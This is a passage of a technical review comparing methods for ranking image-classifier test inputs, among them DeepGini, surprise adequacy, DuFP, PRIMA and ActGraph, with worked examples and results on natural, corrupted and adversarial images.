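At $\kappa = 0$ the top two classes are equally probable. If they share all the probability, DeepGini is 0.5, which ranks the image below a correctly classified one with probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Testers can therefore end up labelling hard but correctly classified images before they reach a successful attack.

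Even so, the attacked image is unlikely to be far down the list. If the top two classes are tied, the DeepGini score is at least 0.5. Any image with a confidence above 71% scores less than that, since $1 - 0.71^2 < 0.5$. If the network is confident about most of the test set, an image from a barely successful attack therefore ranks near the front.

At $\kappa = 5$ with ten classes, the score lies between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. An image that the network classifies with 90% confidence scores at least 0.18, so the attacked image ranks below all such images. At $\kappa = 10$ the score is below 0.001, and the attacked image is near the bottom of the list.

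### Repairing the probabilities

Nearest-neighbour smoothing (NNS) corrects an image's probabilities using those of similar images. As Chen, Sun and colleagues describe it, the method finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in the unlabelled test set and computes

$$\hat p(x) = \alpha\, p(x) + \frac{1-\alpha}{k} \sum_{x' \in \text{neighbours}} p(x')$$

The experiments use $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the image's own probabilities have the same weight as those of its ten neighbours combined. Suppose a network misclassifies a seven as a nine, with probabilities of 0.95 for "nine" and 0.05 for "seven", and its neighbours average 0.55 and 0.45. Smoothing changes the image's probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which raises its DeepGini score from 0.095 to 0.375.

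The repair works only if the network's predictions for the neighbours are less wrong, or at least less certain, than its prediction for the image itself. If the neighbours are real nines that the network classifies with 95% confidence, averaging changes nothing. Chen, Sun and colleagues suspect that this happens often, because neighbours with similar features tend to have similar outputs. Adversarial images that lie close together could also reinforce one another's wrong class, though this is an inference from the formula.

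Because the neighbours come from the test set, adding or removing other images can change an image's score. The search also takes time. In Chen, Sun and colleagues' tests, NNS took an average of 368 seconds to rank 10,000 images, compared with under 5 seconds for DeepGini.

FAST changes the features instead. It removes those that contribute little to correct predictions and recomputes the probabilities from the rest:

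1. For each class, take training images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, using a threshold of 0.9.
2. Set one feature in a chosen layer to zero and measure how far the average confidence falls. The fall is that feature's contribution to the class.
3. Repeat for every feature, and mark a fixed percentage with the smallest contributions as redundant for that class.
4. For a test image, find the predicted class, set that class's redundant features to zero and run the remaining layers again.
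5. Apply DeepGini or another confidence score to the new probabilities.

An invented example shows how this could expose a confident error. Suppose the raw score for "nine" is the sum of a loop feature and a background feature, and the raw score for "seven" is always 1. A real nine has a loop value of 5 and a background value of 0.2, so the network is 98.5% confident. Removing the background feature lowers its confidence only to 98.2%. A misclassified seven has a loop value of 1 and a background value of 4, which also gives 98.2% confidence in "nine". Removing the background feature leaves both classes with a score of 1, so confidence falls to 50% and the seven moves towards the front of the ranking.

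FAST therefore assumes that confident errors get much of their confidence from features that correct predictions barely use. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested this on a clothing network and a CIFAR-10 network. They found that the features that contributed least to confident correct predictions could still contribute substantially to confident errors. But the most important features, which FAST keeps, also had a large effect on confident errors, so a misclassified seven with a convincing loop, for example, would keep its high confidence.

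Testing one feature at a time keeps the computation manageable but can mislead. If two features carry the same information, removing either one may change little, so FAST could mark both as redundant even though the network needs one of them. Chen, Sun and colleagues built their test sets from unmodified and corrupted images, so their results don't show whether FAST removes the features that an attack exploits.

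### Surprise adequacy

Distance from the training data can reveal an unfamiliar image even when the network is confident. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so an image unlike anything in the training data can still get a probability near 1 if one raw score is much higher than the others. The distance between the image's feature vector and those of the training images doesn't depend on that gap.

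*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced two measures of an image's distance from the training data. Both compare a new image's activations with those of training images that the network puts in the same class. An image classified as a nine can therefore be surprising even if it resembles training images in other classes.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training images surround the new one. It places a smooth bump, usually a bell curve, on each training image's activations and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new image's position. If $\alpha(x)$ is the list of activations, $T_c$ the set of training images that the network assigns to class $c$ and $K$ the bump, the density and the surprise are

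$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|T_c|} \sum_{x_i \in T_c} K\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f(x)$$

With one activation, one training image and a bell curve of width 1, LSA is 0.92 at the training image and 5.42 at a distance of 3. In this simple case, LSA grows with the square of the distance. With many training images, it depends mostly on the closest ones.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) divides one distance by another. The numerator is the distance from the new image to $x_a$, the nearest training image in the predicted class. The denominator is the distance from $x_a$ to $x_b$, the nearest training image in any other class:

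$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b)\|}$$

If the distances are 2 and 8, DSA is 0.25. If the other class is 4 away instead, DSA is 0.5. An image can therefore score high because it is far from its predicted class or because another class is close. Kim and colleagues wanted both effects, since they expected images near a class boundary to be useful tests.

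Both measures suit images far from the training data, such as a heavily fogged photograph whose activations don't resemble those of any clear photograph. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they included increasingly surprising images. But they warn that a very surprising image may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign given to a network that classifies animals.

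A model can misclassify an image that has low surprise. For example, a seven's feature vector may lie among those of real nines. Both measures then compare the image with the training nines, so its surprise is low. It might be very surprising compared with the training sevens, but the tester would need to know its true class to make that comparison.

Adversarial images are often more surprising than ordinary test images, but this depends on the attack, the layer of the network and the definition of surprise. Kim and colleagues used the ROC-AUC to measure how well LSA separated the two. This is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. For Carlini-Wagner digits, LSA reached over 99% in three layers but only 38% in the last hidden layer, where the attacked digits tended to be less surprising than unmodified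 ones. In that same layer, DSA reached 99% on Carlini-Wagner digits and LSA reached 94% on JSMA digits.

### Movement cost and changes during training

Other scores use how easily the network's output changes. Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023), in *CertPri*, rank images by movement cost, the smallest change to an image that would raise the probability of its predicted class to a set target. Images with the lowest cost come first. For an image with confidence $p$, the target is

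$$\min\{\,p\,[1+\log(1+p)],\; 1\,\}$$

An image with a confidence of 0.5 has a target of 0.70, and an image with a confidence above about 0.66 has a target of 1. The target, which Zheng and colleagues call a class center, is a probability that varies from image to image, not the average position of the training images in a class.

One way to rank images is to start with those for which the model's confidence is easiest to raise. Zheng and colleagues computed how much 5,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped by confidence, had to change to raise it, and found that misclassified photographs tended to need smaller changes. They argue that a misclassified image contains features of several classes, so a small change towards one of them has a large effect, while a correctly classified image is already stable.

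CertPri ranks by a lower bound on the cost. If $L$ is the steepest rate at which the gap between the current probability and the target can change near the image, the cost is at least

$$\gamma_L = \frac{\text{target} - p}{L}$$

To estimate $L$, the method samples random points around the image, records the steepest slopes and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate to a maximum. The bound is guaranteed only if this estimate is at least as large as the true maximum. Even then, it guarantees only a minimum distance the image must move before the prediction changes, and a short distance doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong.

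The formula gives CertPri a possible way to find confident failures. When the target is 1, the numerator is $1-p$, which shrinks as confidence rises, but the slope of the probability shrinks too. With two classes, that slope is $p(1-p)g$, where $g$ is the rate at which the lead in raw scores changes with the image. If the slope at the image stands in for $L$, the bound is about

$$\frac{1-p}{p(1-p)g} = \frac{1}{pg}$$

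Between 90% and 99% confidence, $1/p$ hardly changes, so the ranking depends mainly on $g$. A confident failure can therefore come early only if small changes to the image strongly affect its raw scores.

MaxP measures confidence, and CertPri measures sensitivity to small changes. Li and colleagues group both with methods meant to detect departures from the training distribution, but the formulas don't support that grouping because neither compares the test image with training images.

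Liu and colleagues look at how predictions changed during training. They start from neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in a classifier's training. Feature vectors within each class gather around their average, and the class averages move towards equal spacing. The network then approximately follows the rule of choosing the class whose average is nearest to the input's feature vector.

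Their method, NCIP, compares the final network with checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. For a set $S$ of checkpoints that includes the final network $T$, instability is

$$\text{TVD}(x) = \frac{1}{2|S|} \sum_{m \in S} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \big|p_c^{(m)}(x) - p_c^{(T)}(x)\big|$$

Suppose the final network gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and two earlier checkpoints give (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2). These differ from the final network by 0.3 and 0.1, and the average over all three, counting the final network's difference as 0, is 0.13. NCIP standardises this value across the test set and adds one minus the final network's margin, also standardised. An image moves forward in the ranking if its predictions changed during training or if the final network's top two probabilities are close.

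Despite its name, NCIP uses neural collapse only to help choose checkpoints, by measuring how evenly spaced the final layer's class weights are. The instability formula contains no distance to a class average. NCIP picks 30 checkpoints whose weight spacing varies from the last 90% of those saved, so in a run of 100 epochs (passes through the training data) they can come from as early as epoch 11. On CIFAR-10 with one of the two networks tested, the instability term alone achieved the same full-list RAUC as the complete method.

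Instability across checkpoints might reveal an adversarial image, because the attack fools the final network and earlier checkpoints may have slightly different boundaries. Liu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0 in their Carlini-Wagner attack, which should make the checkpoints more likely to classify the image differently. A larger $\kappa$ could make the image fool the checkpoints as well, since Carlini and Wagner found that high-$\kappa$ digits often fooled a second network. This effect of $\kappa$ on the checkpoints is a prediction from how the attack works. A natural failure can also be stable if the network learned early in training to treat that odd seven as a nine and never changed its answer.

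### Ambiguity and atypicality in one score

Li and colleagues' method DuFP, published in September 2026, combines an image's ambiguity with its atypicality. Ambiguity is how closely a second class competes with the predicted class. Atypicality is how far the image lies from the training examples of its predicted class. DuFP measures both using the feature vectors of labelled training images.

The first step estimates how densely each class surrounds the test image. For class $c$, DuFP finds the distance $r_c$ that takes in a fixed proportion $\eta$ of that class's training images. With $\eta = 1\%$, this is the distance to the 50th nearest image in a class of 5,000 and to the fifth nearest in a class of 500. If the feature vector $z$ has $d$ entries and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the estimated density is

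$$\hat f(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d\, r_c^{\,d}}$$

A short distance means high density. Using a proportion instead of a fixed number of neighbours keeps a large class from looking dense just because it has more images.

DuFP then combines each density with the class's share of the training set, $\pi_c$, to estimate the probability of each class given the feature vector. The predicted class is $\hat c$, and the strongest competitor, $c^*$, is the other class with the highest estimated probability. The two scores are

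$$s_{\text{amb}} = \frac{\hat P(c^* \mid z)}{\hat P(\hat c \mid z)}, \qquad s_{\text{atyp}} = \frac{1}{\hat f(z \mid \hat c)}$$

An ambiguity score of 1 means that the neighbouring training images support the predicted class and its strongest competitor equally. The score can exceed 1, even if the network is confident, when those images favour a class other than the predicted one. It considers only the strongest competitor because Li and colleagues assume that modern networks concentrate their predictions on two classes. An image that could plausibly belong to five classes therefore doesn't score higher because of the other three, as it would in DeepGini.

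Substituting the density formula and taking logarithms shows how closely the scores are related:

$$\log s_{\text{amb}} = d \log \frac{r_{\hat c}}{r_{c^*}} + \log \frac{\pi_{c^*}}{\pi_{\hat c}}, \qquad \log s_{\text{atyp}} = d \log r_{\hat c} + \text{constant}$$

Atypicality depends only on the distance to the predicted class, while ambiguity compares that distance with the distance to the competitor. The logarithm of atypicality is LSA with a different density estimate and a different grouping of the training images. DuFP groups them by their true class, and LSA groups them by the class the network predicted.

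The last step rescales both logarithms over the whole test set, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and takes a weighted sum:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde s_{\text{amb}} + \lambda\,\tilde s_{\text{atyp}}$$

The ranking uses only ambiguity when $\lambda = 0$ and only atypicality when $\lambda = 1$. If the classes are equally large, rescaling cancels the factor $d$, so the length of the feature vector doesn't affect the relative weight of the two scores.

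### Which errors each score misses

Li and colleagues use two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, to illustrate the reason for combining the scores. Ambiguity is high near the boundary between the classes but low in some areas far outside both crescents. Atypicality is high in those outer areas but too low near the boundary. The combined score is low only along the crescents.

The example below uses invented distances to show how this affects a ranking. The training nines form a long band in a two-dimensional feature space, and the training sevens lie just past one end of it. The classes are equally large, and the network predicts "nine" for all six test images. The table gives each image's atypicality relative to that of a typical nine, and the weighted sum uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

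| Test image | Distance to nines | Distance to sevens | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical nine | 1 | 9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine close to the sevens | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Unusual nine beside the band | 3 | 12 | 0.06 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Seven between the classes | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Seven far past the other end | 8 | 24 | 0.11 | 64 | 0.75 |
| Seven among the nines | 1 | 9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

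The network misclassifies only the three sevens. Ambiguity ranks the seven between the two classes first, but it ranks the nine close to the sevens above the faraway seven. The faraway seven is far from both classes but three times closer to the nines, so comparing the two distances supports the network's answer.

Atypicality ranks the faraway seven first, but it ranks the unusual nine ahead of the seven between the classes. That seven is fairly close to the training nines, and atypicality does not account for the training sevens nearby.

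The weighted sum puts both of these failures ahead of all three correctly classified nines. It can't rank the seven among the nines ahead of the typical nine, because the two have the same distances and therefore the same score for every value of $\lambda$. A tester would need something other than these distances to find that seven.

The balance between the scores also depends on the other images in the test set. Suppose we add an image at a distance of 64 from the nines and 192 from the sevens. It is as ambiguous as the faraway seven, but it extends the range of atypicality values. The faraway seven's weighted sum then drops from 0.75 to 0.50, while that of the seven between the classes drops only from 0.67 to 0.58, so the two swap ranks. DuFP scales all feature vectors to length one, which limits distances to 2 and makes such extreme outliers less likely. But the effective weight of each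 score still depends on its range in the test set.

### Attacked and unattacked images with the same scores

Neither ambiguity nor atypicality can show whether an image is adversarial. A Carlini-Wagner digit made with $\kappa = 0$ and an unaltered ambiguous digit both have high ambiguity if their feature vectors lie between the same two classes. An attacked image with unusual activations can have the same atypicality as a photograph taken in fog. A ranking may put all these images near the front. Labelling them would show that the network misclassified them, but not why.

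An attacker who knows the ranking method can also aim for low scores. To test this, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial images and then altered them further to raise the highest class probability, to as much as 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on ImageNet. They made another test set with an attack that tries to change the predicted class and bring the activations closer to those of the training images. If the attack fully achieved the second goal, the resulting image would have the same scores as the seven among the nines.

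## Rankers trained on mutations and on activation graphs

DeepGini, surprise adequacy and DuFP each use a fixed formula. A trained ranker instead learns a rule from images that the network got right and wrong, so it needs labelled failures before it can rank anything. Testers can take these from a validation set, which contains labelled images that the network didn't train on.

PRIMA's ranker learns from how the network's predictions change after small mutations to the image or the network. ActGraph's ranker learns from how an image's activations spread along the network's connections.

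### PRIMA: small changes to the image and the network

Wang and colleagues introduced PRIMA in 2021. It adapts mutation testing, in which software engineers plant small faults in a program to check whether their tests notice them. PRIMA works as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of an image and run each one through the network.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the network, called mutants, and run the original image through each one.
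3. Record how the predictions differ from the original prediction.
4. Train a ranking model on these records for images with known labels, then use it to score the unlabelled ones.

Suppose a network classifies two images as nines. It assigns a different class to 40 of 100 altered copies of the first image, and 30 of 100 mutants of the network assign a different class to the image itself. For the second image, the counts are two and one. If the misclassified images in the ranker's training data also changed class often, the ranker puts the first image ahead of the second.

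PRIMA is based on the premise that misclassified images react differently to small changes than correctly classified ones do. The geometry of noise suggests when this should hold. Where the decision boundary is roughly flat, random noise changes the predicted class more often for images closer to the boundary, so the number of changed predictions is a rough measure of closeness.

The premise is plausible for a Carlini-Wagner image made with $\kappa = 0$, which sits on or just past the boundary, and for a JSMA image, because JSMA stops as soon as the network predicts the target class. It's less plausible for Carlini-Wagner images with a large $\kappa$, which often fool a second network and so will probably fool most mutants too. If these images change class less often than ordinary ones, a trained ranker could still find them, but only if its training data included such images. A ranker that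 had learned to prioritise images whose class changes often would put them last.

Small changes to an ambiguous digit strongly affect the network's output whether or not the network classifies the digit correctly, and the network's low confidence already puts such digits near the front of a DeepGini ranking. Rotated images are better candidates for mutation-based ranking. Engstrom and colleagues found that a network's error rises and falls irregularly with the angle, so turning a misclassified image slightly further may well change the prediction.

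Corrupted images are a problem for the premise. JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' network on very noisy photographs by 47 percentage points, so at least 47% of these images went from a correct prediction to a wrong one. A strong reaction to compression was therefore common among correctly classified images.

The hardest case is an image of a seven whose feature vector matches that of a real nine. A mutant that differs from the original model only in the final layer gives the same output for both images. Changing the pixels or the earlier layers might still separate them, because two different images can reach the same feature vector in different ways. PRIMA might therefore find some confident natural failures that DuFP can't.

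Zheng and colleagues called PRIMA the state of the art in 2023 and put its average advantage over confidence-based methods at 10%. In 2026, however, Li and colleagues could not apply its official code to a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, or to BERT, a network for text.

### How ActGraph turns an image into numbers

Chen and colleagues designed ActGraph to avoid mutations. It treats each neuron as a node in a graph and each connection as an arrow to a neuron in the next layer. The network's weights are the same for every image, so the graphs for different images differ only in their activations.

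1. Average the activations and weights. In a convolutional layer, each neuron produces a grid of activations called a feature map, and each connection has a small grid of weights. ActGraph replaces every grid with its average.
2. Normalise the averages. Within each layer, the smallest activation becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The weights between two layers get the same treatment.
3. Form the adjacency matrix, a table of the strengths of all the arrows. The arrow from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ has strength $A_{ji} = w_{ji}\,\varphi_i$, where $w_{ji}$ is the normalised weight and $\varphi_i$ is the normalised activation of the receiving neuron.
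4. Add up the arrows that enter each neuron. This sum, the weighted in-degree, is the node feature: $nf_i = \sum_j A_{ji} = \varphi_i \sum_j w_{ji}$.
5. Aggregate once more to get the "center node feature", $cnf_i = \sum_j A_{ji}\, nf_j = \varphi_i \sum_j w_{ji}\, nf_j$.
6. Keep the center node features of the last two layers and give them to the ranker.

The node feature is only the neuron's activation multiplied by a constant, since the weights never change. The center node feature contains more information. It is large when a neuron is active and has strong connections from other active neurons.

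ActGraph uses only the last four layers of the network. Neurons in the first of these have no incoming edges in the graph, so their node features are 0. This makes the center node features of the next layer 0 as well, so only the last two layers have usable values.

The ranker is XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It learns from images marked 1 if the network misclassified them and 0 if it didn't. In most of the experiments, Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,000 images of each kind. Natural failures were scarce for digits, so they sampled the same few mistakes repeatedly. This balanced the training data but gave the ranker no new examples.

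### A three-layer network worked by hand

Consider an invented network with two input neurons, three hidden neurons that respond to a bar, a stem and a loop, and three outputs for "seven", "nine" and "zero". The weights into the bar neuron add up to 2, and those into the stem and loop neurons add up to 1 each. These are the weights from the hidden neurons to the outputs, which already run from 0 to 1:

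| Hidden neuron | To "seven" | To "nine" | To "zero" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stem | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Loop | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A seven with a short bar has hidden activations of 1, 4 and 0. Its raw scores are $1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$ for "seven", 4 for "nine" and 0 for "zero", so the network misclassifies it as a nine.

Normalising gives 0.25, 1 and 0 for the hidden neurons and 0.75, 1 and 0 for the outputs. The hidden node features are $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ for the bar, $1 \times 1 = 1$ for the stem and 0 for the loop. The center node features of the first two outputs are then

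$$cnf_{\text{seven}} = 0.75\,(1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1) = 0.75$$

$$cnf_{\text{nine}} = 1\,(1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) = 1$$

The value for "zero" is 0 because its normalised activation is 0. The same calculation for a clear seven and a clear nine gives:

| Image | Hidden activations | Prediction | cnf "seven" | cnf "nine" | cnf "zero" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear seven | 4, 2, 0 | Seven | 2.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
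| Clear nine | 0, 4, 2 | Nine | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Seven with a short bar | 1, 4, 0 | Nine | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

From many such examples, a ranker could learn that two large values often mean a mistake. Ranking the images by softmax confidence, lowest first, would also find this failure, since the confidence is 72% for the seven with a short bar, 95% for the clear seven and 91% for the clear nine.

The methods differ if all the hidden activations of the misclassified seven become four times larger. Its raw scores become 12, 16 and 0, and the network's confidence in "nine" rises to 98%, which puts the image last in a confidence ranking. Normalising removes the factor of four, so the center node features stay at 0.75 and 1. This could help ActGraph find some high-confidence adversarial images, but the benefit depends on using raw scores as the output activations. With softmax probabilities, the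 feature for "seven" would fall from 0.36 to 0.02.

ActGraph can't separate every failure either. A seven with hidden activations of 0, 4 and 2 has exactly the same features as the clear nine.

The example follows the definitions in steps 3 to 5. Chen and colleagues' full formula for the center node feature uses the sending neuron's activation where the definitions have the receiving neuron's. With that formula, the values would be 0.63, 1.00 and 0 for the misclassified seven and 0.50, 1.13 and 0.25 for the clear nine, making the two images harder to tell apart.

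### The premises behind ActGraph

ActGraph assumes that the activation graphs of failures differ from those of correctly classified images. To illustrate this, Chen and colleagues drew the graphs of four handwritten digits, keeping only arrows stronger than 0.4. For a seven and a nine that the network classified correctly, the last layer's arrows led only to the correct class. The other two images were sevens that the network classified as nines, one a natural failure and one a Carlini-Wagner image. In both of their graphs, the last layer's arrows led to both "seven" and "nine". The graph of the attacked seven resembled that of the correctly classified seven in the early layers and differed more in the later ones.

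Four digits are too few to establish the pattern, which may be ordinary low confidence. An arrow can be stronger than 0.4 only if the normalised activation of the receiving neuron is above 0.4, since no weight exceeds 1. If the output activations are softmax probabilities, such an arrow into the true class means that class has more than 0.4 times the probability of the predicted class, which limits the network's confidence to about 71%. DeepGini would put such an image near the front. The premise would be wrong for any sizeable group of failures whose graphs match those of correctly classified images of the predicted class, and the obvious images to check are sevens that lie among the nines.

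The difference must also remain after averaging for ActGraph to detect it. A feature map with one strong response at the top has the same average as one with an equally strong response at the bottom. The weights 1 and −1, which together detect an edge, have the same average as two zeros. Normalising also turns the most negative weight between two layers into 0, so a connection that strongly suppresses a neuron looks like no connection.

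A direct test would be to train one ranker on the full feature maps and another on their averages, using the same layers and images. If the first found many more failures, averaging would be discarding useful information. Chen and colleagues compared ActGraph with a ranker trained on the class probabilities and the last hidden layer, and ActGraph did better on average. But the two rankers also differ in which layers they use and in whether they include the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

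The remaining premise is that a ranker trained on one kind of failure also works on others. Chen and colleagues trained rankers on one kind, such as rotated images, and tested them on a mixture of natural failures, rotated images, JSMA images and Carlini-Wagner images. The test set contained 2,000 failures, and they scored the first 100 and the first 500 places in the ranking. If a quarter of the failures were Carlini-Wagner images, a ranker that recognised nothing else could fill all 500 places with them and get a perfect score. A high score on the mixture is therefore weak evidence that a ranker works on kinds of failure it was not trained on. A stricter test would be to train a ranker on Carlini-Wagner images and use it to rank a set whose only failures are natural ones. A result close to random order would refute the premise.

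Except for the set of natural failures, each training set pairs correctly classified normal images with manipulated images that the network misclassifies. The set of rotated failures therefore contains no rotated images that the network classifies correctly, so a ranker trained on it could learn to recognise rotation instead of failure. Adding correctly classified rotated images and unsuccessful attacks to the test set would show which it had learned.

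### Mutating an imitation of the network

PRIMA and ActGraph need access to the network's weights. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) describes a method for testers who can see only the predicted classes. They train a second network, called a behavioural model, to imitate the one under test, and then mutate the behavioural model.

The imitation is first trained on a small set of images, labelled with the tested network's predictions. After each round of training, the method uses the Jacobian, the same table of derivatives that JSMA uses, to generate altered images. It keeps those on which the two networks disagree, labels them with the tested network's predictions and trains the imitation again. Training stops when the two agree often enough or agreement stops improving. The method needs no human labels because the imitation is meant to copy the tested network's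 predictions, including its mistakes.

The method then makes mutants of the imitation by adding random noise to its weights, inverting the activations of some neurons or switching neurons within a layer. An image's mutation score is the proportion of mutants whose predictions for it differ from the unmutated imitation's. Rahman and Eisty expect the tested network to misclassify images with high scores.

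To save computation, the method runs a sequential probability ratio test, which checks after every mutant whether there is enough evidence to decide. If the mutants disagree on 10% of predictions for ordinary images, for example, the test might compare a rate of 15% with a rate of 5%. Each disagreement then makes the higher rate three times as likely relative to the lower one, and each agreement multiplies that ratio by 0.89. With error limits of 5%, the method selects an image once the ratio reaches 19. Three disagreements in a row are enough to select an image, while rejecting one takes 27 agreements in a row. Images selected earlier rank higher.

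Choosing how much to mutate is difficult because mutants with too little change give the same answers as the imitation, and mutants with too much change disagree even on ordinary images.

The method is for testers who already have a set of adversarial images and want to find the attacks that succeeded. Rahman and Eisty made their sets with JSMA and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and did not test the method on a separate set of natural failures. The attacked images probably included some natural failures, though. One clothing classifier misclassified 10.4% of the unmodified images and 30.6% after the FGSM attack, so up to about a third of the errors may have predated the attack.

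Rahman and Eisty's figures don't support their conclusion that their method orders images better than the alternatives. The method's APFD lies between 0.494 and 0.505 in all 24 combinations of network, image set, attack and mutation type, and random order averages 0.5. One possible reason is that unsuccessful attacks can also leave images just short of the boundary, where mutants would disagree about them too.

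Their evidence that the method selects the right images is also hard to accept. In one digit experiment, the method found 95% of the failures, but a random selection of the same size found 87%. A random selection can find that many only if it contains about 87% of all the images, which would save very little labelling. Two of the detection rates reported for other methods exceed 1, which is impossible for a proportion. The comparison includes neither PRIMA nor ActGraph.

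### Running times

Chen and colleagues timed how long each method took to rank 10,000 images on the same server. These are their average times in seconds:

| Network | DeepGini | DSA | ActGraph | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.7 | 12 | 104 | 8,050 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 19 | 246 | 10,864 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 37 | 306 | 14,517 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 1.4 | 19 | 291 | 15,461 |

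On VGG16, PRIMA took about three hours and ActGraph about four minutes, a ratio of 44. PRIMA is slow because it runs every altered copy of each image through the network, and then runs the image through every mutant. ActGraph needs one run per image, but it also computes the strengths of all the arrows between the layers. The number of parameters alone doesn't predict the running time, since both methods took longer on the ResNet18, which has about 273,000 parameters, than on VGG16, which has 134 million.

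Three hours of computing may be acceptable for a single test of 10,000 images if the ranking saves a specialist from labelling a few hundred of them. The running time matters more when a tester ranks a continuous stream of images or ranks them again after every retraining. If the VGG16 times grow in proportion to the number of images, ranking a million would take almost 13 days with PRIMA, about seven hours with ActGraph and about two minutes with DeepGini.

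## What the ranking experiments found on natural, corrupted and adversarial images

In 2022 Chen and colleagues compared ActGraph with five other rankers, including DeepGini, PRIMA and DSA, on one kind of failure at a time. They used LeNet-5 for handwritten digits, VGG16 and ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, and VGG19 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For natural failures they ranked the original 10,000 test images. For rotated, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner images they mixed 8,000 normal images with 2,000 manipulated ones that the network misclassified. The rotated images include shifted and flipped ones.

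The table gives RAUC-100 for natural failures and Carlini-Wagner images. A random order would average 0.20 on each Carlini-Wagner set.

| Network | Natural: random | Natural: DeepGini | Natural: ActGraph | C-W: DeepGini | C-W: PRIMA | C-W: ActGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.01 | 0.535 | 0.623 | 0.906 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.653 | 0.519 | 0.639 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
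| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 0.586 | 0.574 | 0.559 | 0.989 | 0.954 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.30 | 0.828 | 0.885 | 0.430 | 0.948 | 0.955 |

### DeepGini's trouble at the top of the list

DeepGini's RAUC on the Carlini-Wagner images looks much better over the whole list: 0.997, 0.979, 0.976 and 0.853, in the order of the table. These values convert into average ranks. With 2,000 failures among 10,000 images, a whole-list RAUC of $R$ means that the average failure sits at about rank

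$$10{,}001 - 9{,}000.5\,R$$

A perfect ranking gives an average rank of about 1,000 and a random one about 5,000. DeepGini's averages are about 1,030, 1,190, 1,220 and 2,320. A tester who can label 3,000 images would hardly notice a problem with the first three networks, but one who can label only 100 would waste many labels on correctly classified images. With CIFAR-100, this problem extends further down the ranking.

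Chen and colleagues describe the attack as producing false labels with high confidence, but the average ranks suggest otherwise. DeepGini put most of the attacked digits and CIFAR-10 images ahead of most correctly classified ones, so the network must usually have been less certain about the attacked images. This fits a small $\kappa$, the lead in raw score that the attack requires for the wrong class, though Chen and colleagues don't give its value.

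It would also explain the poor start, because a small $\kappa$ produces a near-tie between two classes, and DeepGini ranks images with such a tie below correctly classified images whose probability is spread over three or more classes. CIFAR-100 has many more classes for the probability to spread over, which may be why DeepGini did worst there.

The same experiment's results for Multiple-Boundary Clustering and Prioritization (MCP) support this reading. MCP also relies on the network's confidence output, but it groups images by the class boundary they lie near and picks evenly from the groups. Its RAUC-100 on Carlini-Wagner images was 0.963 with VGG16 and 0.923 with ResNet18, far above DeepGini's 0.639 and 0.559. The output probabilities therefore contained enough information to find these attacks, but DeepGini's formula used it poorly. MCP is weak when there are many classes, and on the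 CIFAR-100 set its whole-list RAUC was 0.478, below the 0.556 expected from a random order.

### ActGraph's gains come from manipulated images

ActGraph's RAUC-100 on Carlini-Wagner images ranged from 0.954 to 1.000. This was much higher than DeepGini's but not much higher than PRIMA's, and PRIMA did slightly better with ResNet18. Results on JSMA images were similar, with ActGraph scoring 1.000, 0.957, 0.927 and 0.746, and DeepGini 0.954, 0.869, 0.888 and 0.551. DSA had the highest score on the JSMA images from CIFAR-100, at 0.834.

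On natural failures, ActGraph and DeepGini both averaged a RAUC-100 of 0.65. ActGraph scored higher on digits and CIFAR-100 and lower with both CIFAR-10 networks. Over the first 500 places, DeepGini led by 0.67 to 0.63. Chen and colleagues report scores at four list lengths for each of the four networks, and DeepGini beat ActGraph in 12 of these 16 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues' summary makes ActGraph look stronger on unmodified images than it was, because it counts rotated images as natural. They report that ActGraph achieved the best result in 17 of 32 natural comparisons, but 14 of those were on rotated images and only three on unmodified ones. ActGraph also has a higher average RAUC-100 than DeepGini over all 16 test sets (0.871 compared with 0.739), but all of that lead comes from the 12 manipulated sets.

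The trained rankers also had an advantage over DeepGini. For each of these tests, Chen and colleagues trained ActGraph's ranker on 1,000 failures of the same kind as those in the test set. Testers can do this if they expect a particular attack, but not if they don't know what is in the images.

### Finding failures or finding manipulation

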